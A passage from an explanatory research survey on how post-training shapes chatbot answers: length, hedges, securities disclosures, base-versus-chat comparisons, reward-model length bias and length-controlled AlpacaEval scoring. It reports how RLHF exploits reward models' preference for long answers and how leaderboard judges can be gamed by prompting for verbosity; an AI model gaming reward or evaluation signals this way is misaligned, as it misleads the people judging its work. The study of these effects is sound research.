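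Han used SFT on 519 examples. To make them, Han collected the starting model's answers and used a rule-based program to rewrite them as short prose, which cut their median length from 1,076 characters to 143. An earlier attempt with 2,992 examples had barely changed the model, because those examples were too similar to what it already wrote.

On 637 general prompts that Han had kept out of training, the style changed almost completely:

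| | Starting model | After style training |
|---|---|---|
| Median length in characters | At least 1,329 | 152 |
| Median number of sentences | 22 | 2 |
| Answers with bullet points | 97.3% | 0.6% |
| Answers with headings | 85.1% | 0% |

The starting model's measured length is a minimum because Han capped answers at 700 tokens, and 74.6% of the model's answers reached that limit. Its sentence count is presumably too low as well. When Han repeated 150 of the prompts with a much higher limit, the starting model's median answer was about 1,480 characters, so the training shortened answers to roughly a tenth of that length.

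Nothing in the training was about warnings. Han tested whether the warnings changed anyway by giving each model 48 prompts about securities, three times each. Korean industry rules call for certain disclosures in such conversations, for example that investors may lose their principal and that deposit insurance doesn't cover the product. Han checked each answer for every disclosure that applied to its prompt, which gave 456 checks per model.

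A strict detector, based on the wording of the rules, found the disclosure in 27.6% of checks for the starting model and 6.1% after style training. A looser detector found it in 36.4% and 14.0%. Both show a fall of about 22 percentage points.

### Assigning the length directly

Han first tried a statistical adjustment for answer length to find out how much of this fall came from length. The adjustment reversed the result, making the style-trained model appear to disclose more. Han rejected it because the training had changed the length, and controlling for a consequence of the training can distort the estimate of the training's effect.

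Han then told both models how long to make their answers, using an instruction in the system prompt and a larger set of 192 prompts. No answer ran into the output limit, so none lost a warning from its last sentence. Han also tested a third version, which had gone through further training on disclosures. The table shows how far each trained version was above or below the starting model, in percentage points:

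| Assigned length | Style training, loose detector | Style training, strict detector | Disclosure training, loose detector | Disclosure training, strict detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 characters | −2.0 | −1.0 | +59.7 | +61.5 |
| 200 characters | +0.7 | −0.3 | +70.7 | +76.5 |
| 400 characters | −5.1 | −3.3 | +71.2 | +82.1 |
| 800 characters | −5.3 | −4.4 | +71.7 | +81.9 |

With style training alone, the gap was 3 to 5 points at 400 characters and above, and too small to distinguish from zero at 200 and below. Han concludes that length is enough to reproduce most of the original fall, but that the experiment doesn't prove the training caused it this way. The small gap at 100 characters is also less informative than it looks, because very short answers may leave little room for a disclosure in either model.

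The remaining 3 to 5 points suggest that style training did more than shorten answers. It may also have removed the parts where qualifications tend to occur. Han built another training set by cutting off the original answers at about the length of the rewritten ones. The share of examples with a hedge fell from 51.5% to 23.5%, because the cut kept the opening, which states a position, and removed later qualifications. Yet the model trained on these examples still wrote about 1,300 characters per answer, perhaps because it had little to learn from its own opening sentences.

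Short answers can still include hedges, however. Han also made examples with a median length of 153 characters, and 59.9% of these examples contained a hedge. A model trained on them wrote answers with a median length of 195 characters.

For the disclosure training, Han instructed a model to include the warnings, kept the answers that passed a rule check, and trained on 1,076 of them with the instruction removed. In the original test without assigned lengths, the strict detector found disclosures in 94.5% of checks after this training, far more than for the starting model. Longer answers don't explain the increase, since with a target of 800 characters, the version trained on disclosures wrote a median of 620, compared with 1,062 for the starting model.

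These results suggest that safety policy doesn't fully explain how often chatbots give warnings. Developers can train a model to give warnings, including brief ones, but warnings can also disappear without any change in safety policy. A decline in warnings or medical disclaimers from one version of a chatbot to the next therefore isn't good evidence of a policy change unless the answers are similar in length. Training that rewards long answers could also produce more warnings as a side effect.

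### How far to trust the disclosure counts

Han's two detectors disagreed most about the model trained to be brief:

| Version | Strict detector's hits | Loose detector's hits | Hits for both | Share of loose hits also marked by the strict detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 126 | 166 | 112 | 0.67 |
| Style training | 28 | 64 | 28 | 0.44 |
| Prompted to disclose | 429 | 449 | 427 | 0.95 |
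| Disclosure training | 431 | 434 | 428 | 0.99 |

The last column ranges from 0.44 to 0.99, but it covers only the cases the loose detector marked. If one also counts the cases neither marked, the two detectors agreed on 85% of checks for the starting model and 92% after style training. Agreement rose by this measure because far more answers contained nothing for either detector to find.

The relative size of the fall also depends on the detector. Both show a drop of about 22 points, but the strict detector's hits fell by 78% and the loose detector's by 61%. The detectors disagree partly because of wording. Of the 14 hits on the starting model that the strict detector caught and the loose one missed, 13 were a clause about investors' responsibility in a word order that the loose patterns didn't cover.

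Han didn't compare either detector with human labels. The strict one passed a test on 18 sentences, but Han wrote those sentences to trigger the patterns or to lack the key phrase. The percentages therefore measure how often recognisable wording appeared, not how often the models met the rules. The very high scores after disclosure training may partly reflect wording that the model learned from examples that had already passed a rule check.

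There is also some doubt about which model produced which answers. The program that ran the disclosure tests took the model name from its own settings without checking it with the server, and Han had reused the same local connection for different versions. The runs were nine minutes apart, so Han could have switched models between them, but the records aren't enough to confirm it. Han therefore reports the model labels in the disclosure results as unverified. Median answer length differed about thirteenfold across the four versions, so it is unlikely that a single model produced all the answers, but some labels could still be wrong.

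## Base models and chat models compared

Han compared versions of one chat model. To find out which habits post-training adds, researchers compare a chat model with the base model it came from. This is hard because a base model only continues text, and the continuation may not contain an answer.

### Where a base model's answer ends

Post-training teaches a chat model to produce a special token at the end of its turn, so the model determines the length of its answer. A base model has learned at most a marker for the end of a document, and one document can contain many answers. The researcher therefore has to decide where to cut the base model's output.

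Suppose a base model receives the egg question and continues as if it came from a page of cooking tips (an invented example):

> Ten minutes, starting when the water boils. Cool it in iced water.
>
> How long should I boil an egg for a soft yolk? Six minutes.
>
> How do I peel a boiled egg? Crack it all over and start at the wide end.

| Where the researcher cuts the text | Length in words |
|---|---|
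| After the first sentence | 7 |
| At the first blank line | 12 |
| After the third paragraph | 42 |

Here, raising the output limit as Han did would only produce more questions about eggs. The prompt also matters, since the same question at the top of a recipe blog might lead to several hundred words before any mention of cooking time.

### Example dialogues

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) report in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that base models given a bare question tend to repeat it, make up further questions, add background, or answer it badly. The remedy is to put a few finished dialogues before the user's question, with labels that show where each question and answer begins. The base model then writes the next answer in the same form, without any change to the model. The labels also help to show where the answer ends.

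The researchers' own version, URIAL, uses three example dialogues and a paragraph of instructions. The example answers open with a greeting such as "Hello!" and end with a reminder or an offer of more help. Two of them give a numbered list. The instructions ask for detailed information and an engaging tone.

Lin and colleagues tried several prompts on Llama-2 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). GPT-4 rated the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5.

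| Model and prompt | Average length in words | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, labels but no examples | 162 | 3.05 |
| Base model, plain examples | 87 | 3.32 |
| Base model, examples retrieved to match each question | 157 | 3.98 |
| Base model, URIAL with three examples | 200 | 4.22 |
| Chat model | 247 | 4.10 |

The same base model wrote 87 or 200 words depending on the examples in its prompt, so the chat model's answers were either 2.8 or 1.2 times as long. The Mistral 7B base model with URIAL wrote longer answers than its chat version, averaging 186 words compared with 155. Estimates of how much post-training lengthens answers are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt used.

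Warnings also depend on the prompt. In one URIAL example, the assistant declines to help someone torture a friend who stole money, and the instructions tell the model to avoid harmful content. Llama-2 7B's average safety score was 4.29 out of 5 with this prompt, compared with 1.97 with plain examples. A count of disclaimers in these answers would partly measure what the researchers put in the prompt.

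### Asking for a set length

Another way to make the two kinds of model comparable is to ask both for the same length. In *The Last Fingerprint*, a study of punctuation and formatting, Freeburg (2026) asked the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics. The base model averaged about 819 words per essay and the chat model about 924.

With a stated length, the chat model wrote 13% more than the base model. In the Llama-2 comparison, the chat model wrote 23% to 183% more, depending on which examples or labels the base model received. Stating a length seems to remove most of the gap, which suggests that post-training mainly changes how much a model writes when nobody specifies a length. However, the evidence comes from only one small pair of models and ten essays, and Freeburg didn't test the same pair without a stated length. The totals could also hide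 large differences between essays.

The base model used 28 headings, bullet points and similar formatting features, compared with five for the chat model. Freeburg attributes the reduction to RLHF, but the comparison can't separate the effects of RLHF from those of SFT because it includes only the models at the start and end of post-training. It does show that post-training doesn't always add headings and bullets.

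### Comparing the models token by token

Lin and colleagues also developed a comparison that avoids the stopping problem, because only the chat model writes. It works in three steps:

1. The chat model answers a question, always choosing the token it considers most probable.
2. At each position, the base model receives the question and everything the chat model has written so far, and ranks the possible next tokens.
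3. The researchers look up the rank of the token that the chat model chose.

A position is unshifted if the chat model's token ranks first in the base model's predictions, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower. With invented ranks, the start of an answer to the egg question might look like this:

| Chat model's token | Rank in the base model's predictions | Position |
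|---|---|---|
| Great | 40 | Shifted |
| question | 1 | Unshifted |
| ! | 2 | Marginal |
| Ten | 3 | Marginal |
| minutes | 1 | Unshifted |

Over 1,000 test questions, 77.7% of positions were unshifted for the Llama-2 7B pair, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. In two other pairs of about the same size, the shifted share was also between 5% and 8%.

Most of the shifted tokens were stylistic, including greetings and pleasantries ("Hello", "Thank", "Great"), transitions ("However", "Instead") and tokens that start a list. Others began an apology or refusal, and "Remember" often introduced a closing reminder. Factual words were mostly unshifted. In an answer about the Chihuahua, for example, the base model's top-ranked tokens included the breed's name and most of the details about its size.

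This is good evidence that post-training gave these models their preambles and disclaimers. It is much weaker evidence about hedges, because a transition such as "However" doesn't by itself weaken a claim.

Preference training isn't necessary for these changes. Two of the three chat models had gone through SFT only, and their frequently shifted tokens were similar to those of the Llama-2 chat model, which had also gone through RLHF. But one of the two, Vicuna, was trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT, so it could have copied habits that ChatGPT had acquired from RLHF.

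### Why a small share of tokens can change a whole answer

Lin and colleagues conclude that post-training is largely superficial, in that it teaches a style while the knowledge comes from the base model. But the percentages understate the change. In the egg example, "Great" is shifted but "question" isn't, because almost any model would write "question" after "Great" there. Yet the base model might never have written either word. Similarly, one shifted "Remember" can lead to a whole sentence of unshifted advice.

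The two models could still write quite different answers despite 77.7% agreement. If agreement at each position were independent, the base model would have a 0.777¹⁰, or about 8%, chance of matching the chat model's first ten tokens.

The shifts were also concentrated near the start of the answer. Later on, the base model gave the chat model's tokens higher and higher probabilities, in some cases close to 1. By then the base model has a long stretch of the chat model's writing in its context, which may work much like the example dialogues in URIAL. A base model that wrote its own opening might continue quite differently, so the high probabilities don't necessarily mean that post-training has little effect on the later parts of an answer.

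### Uncertainty about wording

The models in that study date from 2023 and are small by current standards. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) repeated the analysis on Llama-2 70B, Gemma-2 27B and OLMo 7B, and found that base models were least certain where the chat models differed from them. On school mathematics questions, when the Llama-2 base model gave its top token a probability below 0.1, that token differed from the chat model's more than 90% of the time.

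Much of the uncertainty over the next token concerns wording. When a model starts to answer a question about how long to boil an egg, "Sure", "Hello" and "Ten" are all plausible first words, even if the answer would give the same time in each case. A next-token probability therefore doesn't measure confidence in a fact, so this uncertainty isn't clear evidence that padding shows doubt about the answer.

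Fei and colleagues used the pattern to steer base models. Whenever the base model's certainty fell below a threshold, a much smaller chat model supplied the next word, and the base model continued from there. The small model also determined where the answer ended, which is another way to avoid the stopping problem.

In one example, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a basketball team and 26 get called back. Asked how many weren't called back, Llama-2 70B answered 21 straight away. With help from the small model, it began with "Sure, I'd", later continued with "So, let's", then worked through the problem and reached the correct answer, 17. On the full set of school mathematics problems, this method raised the base model's score from 10.0% to 46.2%.

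An opening phrase can thus help if it leads a model to reason before answering. The greeting probably contributed little, but the experiment didn't test it separately from the cue to work in steps.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

*The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) used the token-shift method to compare models trained on reasoning problems with either SFT or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The main version of the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct.

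| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

SFT shifted far more tokens than GRPO did, and many of them were words from the training examples, such as "requested" and "allowed". The few tokens that GRPO shifted were more often words used in calculation, such as "count" and "sum". Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that SFT teaches a model how to present a solution, while GRPO makes more targeted changes to its reasoning.

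The result fits the earlier evidence that style enters during SFT, but it doesn't show what happens when a base model becomes a chatbot, because the models Zhang and colleagues call "base" had all already been through instruction training. SFT also ran for longer than GRPO, about 1,500 steps compared with 190, and its learning rate (the size of each adjustment) was five times higher. SFT would be expected to shift more tokens anyway, because it trained the models to imitate another model's text, while GRPO trained them on their own answers. And since GRPO rewarded correct answers, whereas RLHF rewards answers people prefer, the 0.2% is little evidence of how human preferences affect style.

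The study also shows why the token-shift method is a poor measure of length. In one GRPO run, the average answer grew 56%, from about 850 to 1,330 tokens. Only one token ends an answer, so a model can learn to stop much later with almost no change in the share of shifted positions. Evaluators' preference for long answers can't explain this growth, because the reward depended only on the final answer. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to more elaborate reasoning.

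### Continuing a human text

Base models are built to continue text, so they are easier to compare with chat models on that task. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave models the first 500 words of human texts from many genres and compared the models' continuations with the human authors' own. They studied register, the style that suits a particular kind of text or situation.

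The base models continued the passage, but the chat models tended to treat it as a task, summarising it, rating it or answering questions in it. Milička and colleagues therefore told the chat models to continue in the same style for at least 5,000 words. Because of this instruction, the study can't be used to compare how long the models' texts would naturally be.

The researchers measured register with a standard method that combines counts of 67 grammatical and lexical features into six dimensions. One runs from "involved" text, which resembles conversation, to "informational" text. Another separates text that relies on the reader knowing the situation ("over there", "later") from text that spells out what it refers to. The researchers then compared each model's shift from the human continuation with the ordinary variation between two halves of a human text.

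In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to human writing overall, with a shift about as large as the difference between the two halves. An older OpenAI base model, davinci-002, also did well, especially at leaving references implicit. Most models failed at this and moved towards explicit references and informational text. The Llama chat model failed completely on some texts, which all ended up with very similar scores whatever their original style.

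Post-training seems to narrow the range of registers a model uses, at least in English. Milička and colleagues couldn't compare base and chat models in Czech because Llama and davinci-002 couldn't produce usable Czech text. Part of the English difference could come from the prompts, since only the chat models received an instruction. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long system prompt from ChatGPT, its register became closer to that of newer OpenAI models than to its own with the short prompt.

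A model could move towards informational text and still hedge as often as before. Involved text contains more verbs such as "assume" and "believe", but the dimension combines many features, so a model could score as more informational just because it used fewer second-person pronouns.

### Markers on request and hedges nobody asked for

*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) includes the most direct comparison of how base and chat models express confidence, though it is a small part of the study. The researchers counted epistemic markers, phrases that express how sure a speaker is, in models' answers to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and CSQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common sense. Base models produced significantly fewer markers than chat models on both sets, so the researchers left base models out of the main experiments.

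However, the prompts told each model to give its answer first and then include exactly one marker of its confidence. A model that left the marker out may have been worse at following instructions, as one would expect of a base model, rather than more confident. Liu and colleagues also describe the result as a difference in linguistic diversity, and a model that wrote "I am fairly sure" every time would have low diversity even though it never omitted a marker.

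Epistemic markers include phrases that strengthen a claim, such as "I am certain", as well as hedges. Each model also identified the markers in its own answers, and GPT-4o mini handled the cases where this failed. Liu and colleagues checked a sample by hand, but a base model could still have missed more of its own markers than a chat model did. Finding fewer markers in base models' answers is therefore weak evidence that post-training makes models hedge more.

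None of these studies counted the hedges that base models write unprompted. A better test would give the base and chat models the same questions without mentioning confidence. It would use several sets of example dialogues that vary in length and in whether they include hedges, and apply the same stopping rule throughout. It would also check the hedge detector on both models' answers.

If the chat model hedged more than the base model with every set of examples, that would be good evidence that post-training adds hedges. But which model hedges more could well depend on the examples, because a base model imitates the kind of text its prompt resembles, and Hyland's counts showed that hedging varies greatly between kinds of text. In that case, there would be no single base-model rate to compare the chat model with.

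## Training on human preferences makes answers longer

Researchers isolate the effect of preferences by comparing the length of an SFT model's answers before and after RLHF. Comparing a base model with a chat model would combine the effects of every stage of post-training. Researchers can also swap the reward model and see whether the length changes.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

A reward model r gives each answer a score. Developers usually fit the scores with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

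P(A preferred) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only this difference affects the probability, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula assigns high probabilities to the choices the evaluators made.

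The formula doesn't specify what the scores should depend on. Suppose a reward model adds 0.005 to the score for every word. If two equally good answers differ in length by 100 words, their scores differ by 0.5, and the longer one wins σ(0.5) = 62% of the time. One extra word would raise its chances only from 50% to 50.1%.

### How RLHF amplifies a small bias

RLHF can turn a slight preference like this into a strong habit. If training fully maximised the reward minus the drift penalty λ, the result would follow a formula that *Reward Bias Substitution* reproduces:

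new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(score / λ)

Suppose λ is 0.1 and the starting model gives a short answer 99% of the time and an equally good answer with 100 surplus words the other 1%. The longer answer's extra 0.5 points multiply its odds by e^5, or about 148. The odds go from 1:99 to 148:99, so the trained model gives the longer answer about 60% of the time.

Real training stops short of this optimum, but the example shows why the size of the scores matters as well as their order. Doubling every score doesn't change the rankings, but it has the same effect as halving λ. A test that only checks how often a reward model picks the better answer therefore can't show how much that model will lengthen answers in training.

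### Experiments from 2023

Researchers had noticed for years that RLHF lengthened answers, but mostly treated it as a side effect. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested how much of the apparent improvement came from length. They trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preference data:

- WebGPT contains answers to general questions, with preferences from human annotators.
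- Stack contains answers to technical questions on Stack Exchange, with upvotes as the measure of preference.
- RLCD contains conversations in which a model wrote both replies, after a prompt that asked for either a helpful or an unhelpful one.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens before RLHF | 100 | 203 | 59 |
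| Average tokens after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, normal RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into length bands 20 tokens wide and compared average reward before and after RLHF within each band. With length held fixed this way, 98% of the reward gain disappeared on WebGPT, 73% on RLCD and 47% on Stack. Length may have mattered less on Stack because answers there were already close to the output limit before RLHF.

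The WebGPT figure is less precise than it looks, because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. When the researchers tripled the drift penalty, the lengths stayed closer together and the gain was much smaller. Length still accounted for all but 15% of that gain.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what the answer says:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

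The formula scores an answer by how close its length is to a target, L, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. When L is 156, an answer of 156 tokens scores 1, and answers of 78 or 234 tokens score 0.5. Models trained on this formula beat the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model about as often as models trained on a real reward model do.

LLM judges made these comparisons, and although they can favour longer answers, that doesn't fully explain the result. When Singhal and colleagues kept the longest of eight answers from the WebGPT SFT model, those answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons with the model's ordinary answers. The model trained on the length formula won 56% with an average of 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty discouraged repetition, so the model had to reach the target length with more descriptive text.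 Without the penalty, its win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

### Countermeasures that failed

Most attempts to stop the lengthening either failed or made the answers worse. Singhal and colleagues first changed the reinforcement learning stage by tripling the drift penalty, excluding very long answers from the updates, subtracting points for length, or rescaling the scores. Several runs failed because the reward stopped rising. The length penalty, for example, worked only on RLCD. In every run that worked, answers were still longer than before RLHF and won only 41% to 49% of comparisons with answers from normal RLHF.

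Changing the preference data had more varied results. One method removed pairs until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On Stack, answers shrank from 203 tokens before RLHF to 148 after it, and beat those from normal RLHF 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the balanced data produced a reward model that picked the preferred answer only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. On RLCD, balancing lowered the correlation between scores and length only from 0.67 to 0.62.

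Another method added pairs in which the worse answer was a reply to a different prompt. This weakened the link between length and score without reducing accuracy, but on RLCD, answers after RLHF were longer than normal (112 tokens instead of 94).

Balancing may fail because a reward model doesn't learn equally from every pair. Singhal and colleagues found that the model's confidence stayed low on most pairs throughout training. Where its confidence was high, it usually gave the longer answer a higher score, even when that was the wrong choice. This helps explain how the length bias grew before RLHF began, from a preference for the longer answer in only 55.7% of WebGPT pairs to a correlation of 0.72 between the reward model's scores and length.

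In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found a similar link between length and score in a different set of preferences, collected by the AI company Anthropic. They trained a large reward model together with a small one that received scrambled input, so that the small one would learn the simple preference for length. They then discarded the small model and used the large one for RLHF.

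### Newer reward models

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since developers have had three years to collect better data. Newer reward models can still make answers much longer, depending on their training data. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected more than 40,000 comparisons for NVIDIA. They trained one reward model on the English data, which covered general questions, science and code, and another on the multilingual data. They then used each to train the chat model Llama 3.3 70B.

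| Test | Characters before RLHF | With the English reward model | With the multilingual reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 1,828 | 6,920 | 1,830 |
| Arena-Hard | 3,020 | 10,203 | 2,946 |
| WildBench | 3,790 | 13,133 | 3,607 |

The English reward model made answers 3.4 to 3.8 times as long, while the multilingual one left their length almost unchanged. In the English data, preferred answers were on average 9% to 19% longer than rejected ones, compared with 4% in the multilingual data. The preferred answers in the English data averaged about 1,800 to 2,300 characters, far shorter than the trained model's answers.

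Wang and colleagues also tested the reward models directly. Both scored a concise correct answer above a concise wrong one about 85% of the time. When the wrong answer was wordy, the English model's accuracy fell to 60% and the multilingual model's to 78%.

This is strong evidence that RLHF can exploit a preference for length, but some of the difference between the two trained models may have another cause. Wang and colleagues selected a model trained for 430 steps with the English reward model and one trained for 90 steps with the multilingual reward model. Training with an older reward model lengthened answers by 10% to 26% in 100 steps. The English and multilingual data also came from different prompts and annotation companies, so the result doesn't show that multilingual data prevents lengthening in general.

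*One Bias After Another* found that some recent reward models overcorrect for length bias. When a correct mathematics answer was padded, these models became more likely to prefer a wrong one. The padded correct answers averaged 477 words, compared with 171 for the concise correct ones and 184 for the wrong ones. The models' developers had selected training data to reduce length bias. Training a chatbot with one of these reward models could make its answers too brief, or make it sacrifice accuracy for brevity.

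Even so, lengthening remains common. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that RLHF doubled the average length of answers from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on Arena-Hard, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With rewards rescaled to discourage excess length, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the model's score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. The model therefore didn't need most of the added length to do well on that test.

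### Lengthening without a preference for length

Answers can also grow because of how the training algorithm divides up the reward. GRPO, which compares several answers to the same problem, gives each answer an advantage: its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the reward depends only on correctness, correct answers in a mixed group have a positive advantage and wrong ones a negative advantage. The standard version then divides by the answer's length:

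weight of each token = advantage / number of tokens in the answer

A positive weight makes a token more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. This leaves out a safeguard against large updates, but it is enough to show the problem:

| Answer | Advantage | Weight per token at 100 tokens | Weight per token at 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1 | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.01 | −0.001 |

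Each token in the long wrong answer receives a tenth of the penalty. Training therefore favours shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones, even though nobody expressed a preference for either.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested this by training a small Qwen base model on mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. With GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had almost stopped rising. When Liu and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation, answer length stopped growing out of control, and wrong answers on five mathematics tests became much shorter. However, the change makes the updates noisier, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026).

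Length still increased along with the reward under both versions, so the division explains only part of the growth. Longer reasoning may also have helped the model solve problems. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers were longer for another small Qwen model trained with GRPO, but this is weaker evidence because harder problems lead to both longer attempts and more mistakes.

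Researchers disagree about how much the division matters. In *RL in Name Only* (2025), a model trained on both correct and wrong answers wrote more than one trained only on correct answers, as one would expect if the weak penalty on long wrong answers caused the growth. But *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is small in GRPO, because updates from correct and wrong answers roughly balance. It finds a stronger effect in a related method, GSPO, where updates from correct answers dominate and push the model towards shorter answers.

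These results all concern reasoning text, mostly worked solutions to problems with checkable answers. They don't show that the division adds pleasantries or side facts to an answer about boiling eggs. However, Liu and colleagues found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, the algorithm used in classic RLHF, even though PPO's published formula doesn't include it. One of the five was TRL, which Singhal and colleagues had used, so the code could have caused some of the lengthening in their experiments. Their reward models clearly favoured length as well.

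If training penalises long wrong answers too weakly, length and error can become linked for reasons unrelated to the model's confidence. A link between them therefore does not by itself show that long answers signal uncertainty.

### Removing length bias from a reward model

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount from the score for every word. This works poorly if the reward model's preference for length isn't constant. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that scores rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens and then flattened or even dipped. Their method, FiMi-RM, estimates the shape of this curve:

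1. Train an ordinary reward model on preference pairs, including whatever length bias it picks up.
2. Train a small second model to predict the first one's scores from length alone.
3. Train the reward model further to predict preferences, while penalising any correlation between its scores and the second model's predictions. Alternate between the two models every eight steps, so that the estimate of the bias stays up to date.

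For a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B, the effect on accuracy depended on which answer people had preferred:

| Test pairs | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer was longer | 80.7% | 73.6% |
| Preferred answer was shorter | 56.9% | 65.7% |
| All pairs | 70.1% | 69.8% |

Zhao and colleagues then used each reward model to relabel preference pairs and trained a chat model on the new labels with DPO. With the corrected labels, the chat model's answers averaged 757 characters instead of 1,089, and its win rate against the SFT model, as scored by the judge, was 67% instead of 62%.

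The correction lowered accuracy on pairs where people preferred the longer answer. Zhao and colleagues don't regard this as a real loss, because a reward model could score 100% on those pairs by looking only at length. This is a good reason not to take the original 80.7% at face value. But some of the longer answers were presumably better because they explained more, and the correction could have removed part of the reward for those explanations too.

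A length correction can also look successful across different prompts but fail within individual ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* retested an existing method that had reduced the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 across a mixed set of prompts. But RLHF depends on differences between answers to the same prompt. Within individual prompts, all four newer reward models tested favoured shorter answers after the correction, and three had a stronger link with length than before. FiMi-RM also measures correlation across different prompts, so it could have the same weakness.

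Training that shortens answers can also make them worse in other ways. The same paper reports training Llama 3.2 3B with a reward that subtracted points for every token, with four runs at each strength of the penalty. The average answer fell from 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the strongest. Over the same range, the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the drop in accuracy on open-ended ones.

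Confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their starting levels after RLHF without the length penalty, so the penalty probably caused the changes in both. Penalizing length also discourages hedges, because they add words. The paper surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed one bias without creating or strengthening another.

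### Do longer answers deserve their reward?

A longer answer can contain more useful information, and evaluators who prefer it for that reason aren't biased. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, preferred answers were longest relative to rejected ones in the code data, where annotators had instructions to consider whether the code had enough comments. A reward model that correctly learned to favour well-commented code would also favour longer answers.

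Wang and colleagues also defend some of the text their English reward model encouraged. When a user asked for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music in plain text, the trained model provided one. It also explained the notation, described its musical choices, recommended software and gave tips for composing. Wang and colleagues argue that a beginner might value these additions, and that skipping a paragraph is easier than asking a follow-up question.

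But extra information is useful only if it is correct. The model's explanation describes the final note, "A4", as a whole note. It is a half note, because the tune's default length is an eighth note and the "4" multiplies that by four. The beginner the explanation was meant to help might not notice the mistake.

The objection is also hard to reconcile with the tests that control for quality. Useful detail doesn't explain why the English reward model became much worse at rejecting wrong answers when they were wordy, or why balancing the Stack data produced answers that were both shorter and more often preferred. Longer answers probably deserve some of their extra reward, but these reward models gave them more than the content justified.

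RLHF could also pad answers to easy questions if the reward model learned to favour length on questions that need long answers and applies that preference to all questions. This fits with the excess text YapBench found in answers to simple factual questions, but none of these training experiments measured such answers separately.

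## Correcting evaluation scores for answer length

A preference for long answers can distort tests as well as training. If developers compare two versions of a chatbot using a test that favours length, they will tend to pick the wordier one. Some well-known tests therefore correct their scores for length. The calculation is fairly simple, but deciding how much of a long answer's advantage to remove is harder.

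### How AlpacaEval compares answers

AlpacaEval is an automatic test with 805 instructions, chosen to represent what people typed into an early chatbot demo. The tested model and a fixed reference model, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer every instruction. An LLM judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two answers in random order and gives the probability that the tested model's is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate, so a model exactly as good as the reference scores 50%.

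AlpacaEval's designers at first left length uncorrected because people had similar biases. But once the test became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit the judge's preference for length. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured how easy this was by adding one sentence to the tested model's prompt. The verbose version asked for "as much detail as possible", and the concise one asked for the shortest answer that still gave the necessary information.

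Each cell in the table gives the raw win rate, followed by the rate after the length correction described below.

| Model | Concise | No instruction | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% → 21.6% | 15.8% → 30.2% | 23.2% → 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |

With no instruction about length, Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4 had almost the same raw win rate. Asking only Claude for more detail would have put it almost nine points ahead.

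### The length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues' correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were the same length. It starts with a logistic regression, which predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

P(tested model preferred) = σ(model term + length term + instruction term)

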